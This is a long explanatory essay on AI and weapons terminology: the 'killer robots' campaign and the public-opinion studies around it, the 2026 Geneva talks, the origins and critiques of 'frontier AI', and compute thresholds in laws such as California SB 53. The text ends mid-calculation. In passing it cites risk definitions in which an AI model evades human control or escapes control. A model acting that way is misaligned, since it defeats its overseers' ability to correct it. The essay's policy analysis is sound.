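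### The weapons and the campaign

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its own targets once someone has activated it. Software identifies a target from sensor data, such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, and the weapon fires without a human operator's approval (Human Rights Watch, 2025). An existing example, given in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf et al.), is Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. Once it finds a target that matches its programming, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. A remote-controlled drone may also fly and land by itself, but a person chooses its targets.

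Human Rights Watch argued for a treaty ban in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The following April, it and other groups started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban before armies began to use the weapons. According to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, the coalition grew to 76 organizations, including Amnesty International, in 32 countries.

Before campaigners adopted the phrase "killer robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow had used it as the title of a 2007 article about who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies campaigns of this kind, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, the name "was always more about engaging the media".

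### Does the name frighten people or amuse them?

Critics disliked the name for opposite reasons. In Forbes, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal and moral questions. A commenter on Carpenter's post worried that "comic-book like language" would remind people of the Terminator and help opponents belittle the issue. The name should make people more hostile to the weapons if McNeal was right, but less concerned about them if the commenter was.

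Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. She asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines, using dry military language about autonomous "weapons" for 500 of them and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other 500. She then asked whether they supported a campaign for a ban, which she described to half of them as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to the other half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

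The wording changed both answers only slightly, within the survey's margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons and a majority supported the campaign under both descriptions. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

With 500 people in each half, the survey could have missed a difference of five or six points, but not one as large as the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Respondents also learned from the questions that machines would choose the targets, so they weren't reacting to the name alone. People who only glance at a headline may react differently. Opposite reactions to the name could also have canceled each other out, but this seems less likely because majorities in every political and demographic group opposed the weapons.

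Carpenter thought the name had influenced the press, but she based this on what campaigners told her and the coverage she had seen, not on an experiment. Headline writers still use it. Reports by two news agencies on the November 2026 talks ran under the headlines *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) in The New Indian Express and *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) in The Express Tribune. Nobody can say how many such stories would have appeared if the coalition had called itself the Campaign for Human Control of Weapons.

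Films may have done more than the campaign to associate these weapons with danger. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That counts against the worry that science fiction makes people dismiss the issue. But people who already distrust intelligent machines may choose to watch more of these films.

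### Facts about the weapon

The campaign had a legal reason to care about public opinion. The Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch cited it in *Losing Humanity*. If most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the weapons violate a principle governments have already accepted.

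In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published a study that questioned how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He used emphasis framing, asking some respondents a basic question like Carpenter's and first telling others that the weapons would protect US troops or be more effective than the alternatives. On the basic question, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, and he concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

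Carpenter replied in a later post on Duck of Minerva that people's unprompted answers were the best guide to what they think, and that Horowitz had tested only arguments in the weapons' favor. None of his groups read about civilian deaths or machines going out of control. She also distinguished conscience from preference. Many Americans will accept torture in a survey if the question assumes that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to torture.

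In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so Horowitz wanted to know whether favorable information would weaken that opposition. He also pointed out that a survey about autonomous weapons can't separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, since a pacifist would oppose both a killer robot and a rifle.

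Horowitz and Carpenter both found more opposition than support when people heard no arguments, and both accept that arguments can change opinion, so they disagree less than it first appears. In a real debate, people would hear the military's case as well as the campaign's, as in the competitive framing experiments on nanotechnology. Horowitz's results are therefore a better guide to how opinion might change during a war, while Carpenter's better reflect how it stood before most people had thought about the subject.

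Pacifists object to all weapons, not just autonomous ones, so Rosendorf and colleagues made people choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander was going to attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the story that differed in how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

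When the story gave no error rates, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it about doubled when participants learned that the two drones were equally error-prone, and were another ten times higher when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong people. These ratios imply that support rose from 7% to roughly 13% and then to about 60%. Making the autonomous drone's safety advantage even larger added no significant support, so a sizable minority apparently wanted a human to decide even if more civilians would die.

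A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. Respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37%. Those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, which suggests that fear of errors explains much but not all of the opposition. Telling participants that military officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

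All the participants in that experiment read about an "autonomous drone" rather than a "killer robot", and the great majority rejected it until they learned that it made fewer mistakes. Comparing this with Carpenter's result suggests that a reliable weapon would hurt the campaign more than a frightening name would help it.

The same pattern appears outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a later experiment that Rosendorf, two colleagues and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

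Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked how far people's objections extend to other military uses of AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses, from analyzing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last use had the least support in every country. People rejected it even though the survey item gave it the rather flattering name "defense system".

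For the six uses combined, the best predictor of support was believing that AI benefits society. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it would be too dangerous for their own country to go without it. These are correlations, so they don't show that a good experience with a chatbot makes anyone more willing to accept military AI.

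The results suggest that the name "killer robots" fits only the use of military AI that the public likes least. A system that recommends targets for an air strike is not a killer robot if an officer approves each attack, even if the officer has only a few seconds to do so. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has come to regard this as a gap and has extended its work to AI systems that select targets or advise commanders, which its name does not describe. Its main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

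### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and has 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They took up the subject in November 2013, seven months after the campaign began, so the campaign may have put the weapons on the agenda. But in May of that year Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, had also urged a moratorium on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics", so even the early attention did not depend on the name "killer robots" alone.

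Diplomats never adopted the name "killer robots". Their mandates refer to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the wording of those mandates is the best record of how far the talks have progressed.

| Year | What the members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about emerging technologies in this area |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures |
| 2023 | "Formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind |
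| 2026 | "Elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 |

The original mandate, given in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, led to informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The members then set up a formal group of government experts. The group's later instructions, recorded in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025), require it to work by consensus. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair presented and revised a "rolling text", a draft that could become the basis of an agreement. The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

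The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, had to decide what to do next. Most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a nonbinding instrument. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that existing law already covers the weapons, that governments can update nonbinding rules faster, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch expects the weapons to increase that danger and has warned that they could misidentify people.

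Russia also argued that existing law was sufficient, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on November 21. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" instead. According to the legal news site Jurist, members will decide only at the end of drafting whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework.

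Thöni called the outcome a success for diplomacy in a divided world. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Delegates spent hours of that last night on a handful of words, but the verb may matter less than this suggests. "Elaborate" is a normal word for drafting a treaty. The UN committee that wrote the binding 2024 Convention against Cybercrime had instructions to "elaborate" a convention. The important difference is that the 2026 mandate names only an "instrument", not a convention. If the members had agreed to "negotiate an instrument" and left its legal form open, the United States and Russia could still have refused to make it binding.

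The experts' task has grown modestly since 2021, from considering possible measures to the elements of an instrument, and now the instrument itself. But the consensus rule has not changed, so any member can still prevent a result in 2028.

### How many states want a treaty?

Reports of the conference gave very different numbers of supporters because they counted different things.

| Number of states | What the number counts |
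|---|---|
| 163 | Supporters of a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| 130 | States that have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, midway through the 2026 conference |
| 76 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text |
| 70 | Those among the 76 that belong to the Convention |

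The largest number comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A state can vote for a General Assembly resolution without committing itself to a treaty, so this number is the weakest evidence about the prospects of a ban. The totals of 130, 76 and 70 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 130 is cumulative, so it may include governments that made a supportive speech years ago and never pursued the matter. Some of the 76 had not explicitly endorsed a binding instrument, so the 76 are not simply the most committed part of the 130.

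The number in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is close to the "around 100" that Reuters reported. The headline slightly overstates the states' support, since Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. All of the exact figures come from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. That is no reason to reject them, but the campaign benefits when a newspaper chooses the larger ones.

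The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, counted only about a dozen states opposed. Seventy members are a majority of the 128 and could have started negotiations in November under majority voting, but under consensus any one state could block them.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The term "killer robots" will probably not appear in any agreement, but a phrase about the human role almost certainly will. That phrase could help define the agreement's scope by separating the weapons countries may use from the ones they must give up, so its wording affects policy more directly than the wording of the campaign's name.

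Article 36, a British group that belongs to the campaign, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC wants binding rules to preserve such control. According to Jungherr and colleagues, researchers usually take the term to mean that a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it operates, intervene when something goes wrong and take responsibility for the result. Formal involvement alone is not enough.

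The United States uses a different phrase, slightly older than the campaign. A Defense Department directive of November 2012 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before an attack, by studying the area and deciding whether to launch, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens after the launch. "Appropriate" also lets the level of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, and in some situations it could be very low.

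The two phrases could lead to different decisions about Harpy. Suppose a commander knows that the only radars in an area belong to the enemy's air defenses, that no civilians live nearby, and that Harpy attacks only radars. Launching it could be sound judgment. But if a medical team then parks beside a radar, the people who launched Harpy can't stop the attack once it has found its target. A rule that required appropriate judgment could permit the weapon, while one that required an ability to intervene would forbid it or force its makers to redesign it.

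Both phrases need further definition before they can settle such cases. A supporter of meaningful human control might decide that a commander has enough control if the munition can search only a limited area for a limited time. An official applying the US phrase might decide that a person must approve every strike in a crowded city. The two sides disagree partly about which of them will have to justify itself when the answer is unclear.

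According to ThePrint, the rolling text discussed in Geneva in 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". The compromise takes "appropriate" and "judgment" from the American phrase and "control" from the other, dropping "meaningful". Each side can claim that its idea survived, which helps under a consensus rule. But the wording leaves the question about Harpy, which the drafters will have to answer in 2027 and 2028. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate.

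### Other reasons there is no ban

The governments that resist a treaty have strong reasons unrelated to the name. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which lists the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Russia and Israel are central to current wars or arms programs in which autonomy is useful, and AFP describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to accept limits. A country that expects an advantage from a weapon is unlikely to base its decision to keep it or give it up on the name campaigners chose.

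Procedure has also slowed the talks. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, writes that some states have prevented substantial debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. The group suggests this made it hard to find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 conference.

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaign has struggled partly because it copied the strategy of earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. All three earlier campaigns ended in treaties, but Rosert and Sauer think their strategy does not suit autonomous weapons. A landmine is a particular kind of object, which a treaty can describe and soldiers can destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds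 of weapon, sometimes through a software update. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether a person approves the strike.

This suggests a drawback of the name that neither McNeal nor Carpenter's reader raised. "Killer robots" sounds like a class of machines that governments could collect and scrap, but a workable rule has to cover how people use machines. Rosert and Sauer favor an emphasis on human control, which fits the problem better but is harder to turn into a slogan.

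The earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers show that a disarmament campaign can succeed without an alarming new name, though three cases can't show what a name contributes. "Landmine" and "cluster munition" were ordinary military terms. "Blinding laser" is more vivid, but it only describes the injury. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns also had large numbers of maimed survivors, whose photographs and testimony showed what the weapons did. In 2013 the campaign against autonomous weapons had almost no victims to point to, which may be why it needed an arresting name.

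The cases also differ in where governments negotiated. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the same Convention that is now considering autonomous weapons, so a ban is possible under the Convention's consensus rule. But few armed forces regarded those lasers as essential. For landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of a ban negotiated separate treaties outside the Convention in 1997 and 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider a similar process for autonomous weapons. Opponents could not veto such a treaty, but it would not bind them.

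## Where did "frontier AI" come from, and what does it leave out?

"Frontier AI" is a common name for the models that many lawmakers most want to regulate. AI companies have embraced the name, whereas no arms manufacturer wants its products called "killer robots". "Frontier" can mean that a model is among the best available or that it could be dangerous, and people often mean both. Either way, the term leaves out older and narrower systems, such as the facial recognition software that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. Critics say the term also leads governments to neglect the harm those systems do, but that claim is harder to establish.

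### Who coined it?

In October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained on Twitter that ministers had let the industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI".

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before 2023. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on its history, gives several examples from 2018 and 2019. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as the leader in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest journal article the post identifies, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about medicine. In all of these, "frontier" just meant "cutting-edge", as it had in American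 writing about guided missiles in 1955. A database search can't show who used the phrase first.

The phrase "frontier AI" got its regulatory meaning on July 6, 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applied it to foundation models whose capabilities could "pose severe risks to public safety", for example by helping a non-expert design a biological weapon or by evading human control. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks.

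Stilgoe's mistake is understandable, because the paper refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which sounds as if the term was coined there, and OpenAI posted the paper on its website. But only four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Others worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and Markus Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

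The term spread quickly. On July 26, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the responsible development of such models. When the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce in September, it defined "frontier AI" in almost the same words as a July blog post by Anderljung and two of his co-authors. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 governments agreed that the risks of systems on the "frontier" of general-purpose AI needed attention, according to the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*.

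Stilgoe was therefore wrong about the phrase but partly right about its meaning in policy, which people at AI companies helped to define. It is less clear how much difference the phrase made. The UK had announced £100 million for its taskforce in April, three months before the paper, so ministers had decided to fund work on foundation models before they adopted the new name.

### Cutting-edge or dangerous?

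Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, distinguish two possible meanings of "frontier AI": a model at or beyond the current cutting edge, and any model above a certain level of risk. Suppose a company releases the world's most capable model this year, and it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Three years later, dozens of models are more capable. A law limited to cutting-edge models would no longer cover the old one, even though its advice is just as dangerous and more people can probably get hold of something similar. A law based on risk would still cover it.

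Anderljung and colleagues chose the definition based on danger because it matches the reason for regulating. Some of them preferred a definition based on the cutting edge, since a regulator could then tell which models the law covers without first working out which are dangerous. Toner and Fist also find this more feasible. (Fist was one of the paper's 24 authors, and Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board at the time.) The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes even the best existing model.

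Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. They describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for highly toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was not frontier AI under their definition because it did only one kind of task, and they thought more targeted rules would suit it better.

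They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Most laws on frontier models have used training compute as a substitute.

### Rival names

"Frontier AI" had several competitors in 2023, and each would lead a regulator to look at something different.

| Name | What a regulator would look at | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | How the developer trained the model and whether people can adapt it | Weak and old models too, such as BERT, a language model from 2018 |
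| General-purpose AI | How wide a range of tasks the system can do | Both GPT-4 and a hypothetical system that matches humans at almost everything |
| Advanced AI | Nothing specific until someone defines "advanced" | Depends on the definition |
| Frontier AI | How the model compares with the newest ones, or how dangerous it could be | A small group of general models that changes over time |

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. It describes a model's role in the AI industry, as a base on which others build, and implies nothing about danger. "Frontier AI" is closer to a judgment about which models deserve attention.

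People who wanted to influence policy also compared how the names sounded. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people worried about extreme risks, recommends "advanced AI" as a neutral default and advises against "superintelligence" for most audiences because it sounds like science fiction. It suggests that "frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and cites John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". But it warns that using the industry's preferred term may make speakers seem sympathetic to the industry. This advice is based on impressions rather than experiments.

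### Why the EU chose "general-purpose AI model"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. A program that ranks job applicants would face strict rules because employers use it to make decisions about people's careers. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could rank applicants, write poems and debug code, so it had no single purpose to regulate. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the problem to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

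According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the EU's institutions debated how to include such models until the last minute. Parliament wanted public disclosures for all "foundation models". The Council, which represents national governments, had written rules for "general purpose AI systems". The final law's main term, "general-purpose AI model", combines parts of both.

The choice probably also reflects a legal problem. These models were hard to fit into a law about intended purposes because they were so general, and the new name describes that generality directly. The definition requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform many distinct tasks competently. It mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example, so the law would also cover an equally general model built in some other way. Stanford's definition depends partly on how a model is trained.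 In this respect the EU's definition is more product-based than the one it replaced, whereas EU law on genetically modified crops starts from the technique.

The new name seems to have changed little about which models the law covers. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* equates the Act's term with what researchers call a foundation model, though the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warns that the wording could cover a wide variety of technologies. The more important change was that the law now set duties for models as well as for particular uses, which *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. The Act labels its most capable group of models "systemic risk", a less favourable term than "frontier".

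### Gold rushes and small models

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". The same year, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attacked the metaphor in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that throughout American history, the idea of an open frontier provided a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation. In the California gold rush, for example, miners trespassed on public land yet could stake private claims there. Sanders and Schneier see AI companies doing something similar when they train models on copyrighted work before courts have decided whether this is legal.

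The comparison is about how companies behave, which may have little to do with the word "frontier". Sanders and Schneier's examples include Uber and Airbnb, which exploited or ignored local laws on taxis and hotels without needing the phrase "frontier AI". People with other aims have also used the metaphor, including the founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. The best-known paper on frontier AI argued that self-regulation would not be enough and considered requiring licenses, so the term has also been used to argue for regulation.

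Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that obtained a license, and that rules based on private-sector expertise could favor the industry. The origins of the term "frontier AI" don't prove that this happened, but they are a fair reason to check who benefits from each definition.

Jernite (2026), in *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, objects to the idea that AI has a single frontier, because it implies that bigger models are better and that a few companies should build them. He lists other "frontiers", including cheap training, transparency, speed and small size. One example is VibeThinker, a model from the Chinese company Weibo, which he rates as level with Claude 4 in math and coding even though it has only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jernite works for Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and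 benefits from interest in them. His example still raises a problem for regulators, because a rule that covers only the largest models could miss a small one that is very good at something dangerous.

Defenders of the term answer that these models need a name because they pose distinct problems. Anderljung and colleagues describe three: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and copies can spread quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that society is least prepared for the newest capabilities, and that governments can oversee frontier systems without hiring many more experts because only a few firms build them.

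A narrow category can also spare small developers. When Toner and Fist wrote in 2023, the models that used the most computing power cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules for those models alone would have exempted nearly everyone else. This is a good argument for a narrow definition, but not for the word "frontier", since a law could call the same models "very large AI models". The argument also depends on training staying expensive, an assumption Anderljung and colleagues listed as uncertain. Small models like VibeThinker suggest that this assumption may already be failing for some skills.

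### Does it distract from present harms?

Critics of the term most often complain that it draws attention to speculative disasters and away from people AI is already hurting. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make the broader case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, and accuse corporate labs of misdirecting regulators toward "imaginary scenarios". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* connects the complaint to the term, arguing that governments set up "frontier-AI taskforces" while protections for workers grow outdated.

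Much of this harm does fall outside the category. Toner and Fist wrote that discrimination, disinformation and job displacement do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. Job displacement fits that list less well now that frontier models write so much software. But a landlord can still reject tenants unfairly with a simple scoring program, and a law on frontier models would not cover that. This does not settle whether the category also makes governments less likely to pass a separate law on tenant screening.

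*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of the complaint, that talk of existential risks such as human extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. This is right only if hype has increased, the talk caused the increase, and the increase reduced attention to current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first two steps, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people more worried about extreme risks.

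Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI draws people's attention away from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, each with an opening passage. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

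The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted p-value |
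|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, though only one was statistically significant. The one decrease, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. If reading about catastrophe does distract people from immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

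However, these results can't settle the complaint about "frontier AI". The experiments used emphasis framing, and nobody compared the word "frontier" with another name. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, while critics worry about the effect of years of coverage.

More importantly, survey respondents can rate every danger highly, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for another. A legislative committee, however, has a limited number of hearings and staff, so a day spent on biological weapons leaves less time for tenant screening. Legislators could remain just as worried about discrimination and still do less about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory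 attention. A better test would ask legislators or their aides to divide a fixed number of hearings among several AI problems after reading different briefings.

Governments' actions so far support both sides. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four risk categories from the Bletchley Park summit. Three were misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI", and only one dealt with AI's spread through society. The organizers had said beforehand that other international bodies were already working on problems such as bias and misinformation. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* also describes the summit as a complement to broader work at the United Nations and elsewhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also covered civil rights and labor, but as Noema's article notes, its most forceful obligations applied to large, highly capable models.

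Congress acted on a present harm from AI before it regulated frontier development. As of May 2026, the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), but Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. About two years of warnings about frontier AI had not prevented this, although it is unclear from one law what else Congress might have done.

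Witnesses may influence lawmakers more than terminology does. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. If senators mostly hear from companies that build the largest models, they may focus on those models whatever anyone calls them.

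### Both meanings in 2026

Making Science Public compared "frontier" to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because the word can suggest either innovation or existential danger. Companies still use both meanings. They publish "frontier safety frameworks", which explain how they will handle severe risks, and compete to have the frontier model with the highest scores. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* criticizes Anthropic for presenting AI as both the source of a "century of miracles" and an extreme danger.

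The two meanings often describe the same ability. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models in spring 2026 because the models were so effective at both attacking and defending computer systems. This made them valuable to security teams and dangerous in criminal hands. Such a model is "frontier" in both senses, so the double meaning need not be deceptive. A company would be using strategic polysemy if it stressed the danger to impress investors and then told regulators that "frontier" only meant "new".

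Governments also have both meanings in mind. California's law uses "frontier model" for the models whose risks it regulates, and three US states and the EU now have statutes on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In a memo for lawmakers, Sexton asks them to protect the public from those risks while keeping the American lead over China. A legislator can support a frontier AI bill for either reason, which may help it pass, but its supporters may then disagree about what it should require.

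The category's boundaries are still unsettled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for training compute. It includes specialized models, which Anderljung and colleagues left out, as well as AI agents and robots built on frontier models. Sexton treats agents such as OpenAI's Codex as separate systems that rules for models will not cover. Rules written only for models might fail to address the danger from a model that is harmless in a chat window but can break into a company's network once someone connects it to the right tools.

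## What happens when a label is written into law?

Once a legislature defines a name, companies and courts follow the definition more than the word. For the most advanced AI models, the definition usually depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A US executive order on "dual-use foundation models", a California bill on "covered models", a Senate bill on "advanced artificial intelligence systems" and several laws and bills on "frontier models" all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Their use of the same threshold despite different names suggests that the name had little influence on which models these measures covered, although it may affect how the definitions change later.

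### From a word to a number

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds four definitions on top of one another:

1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.
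3. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model it releases, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

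Danger therefore affects what developers must do, but not which models the law covers. Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier AI by its danger and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is easier to use because a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but usually can't measure what the model can do until after training it. Compute also does well on the three criteria that SB 53 sets for officials who review its definitions: tests should be simple, verifiable by outsiders and usable by developers before training.

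### One model under seven definitions

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is about:

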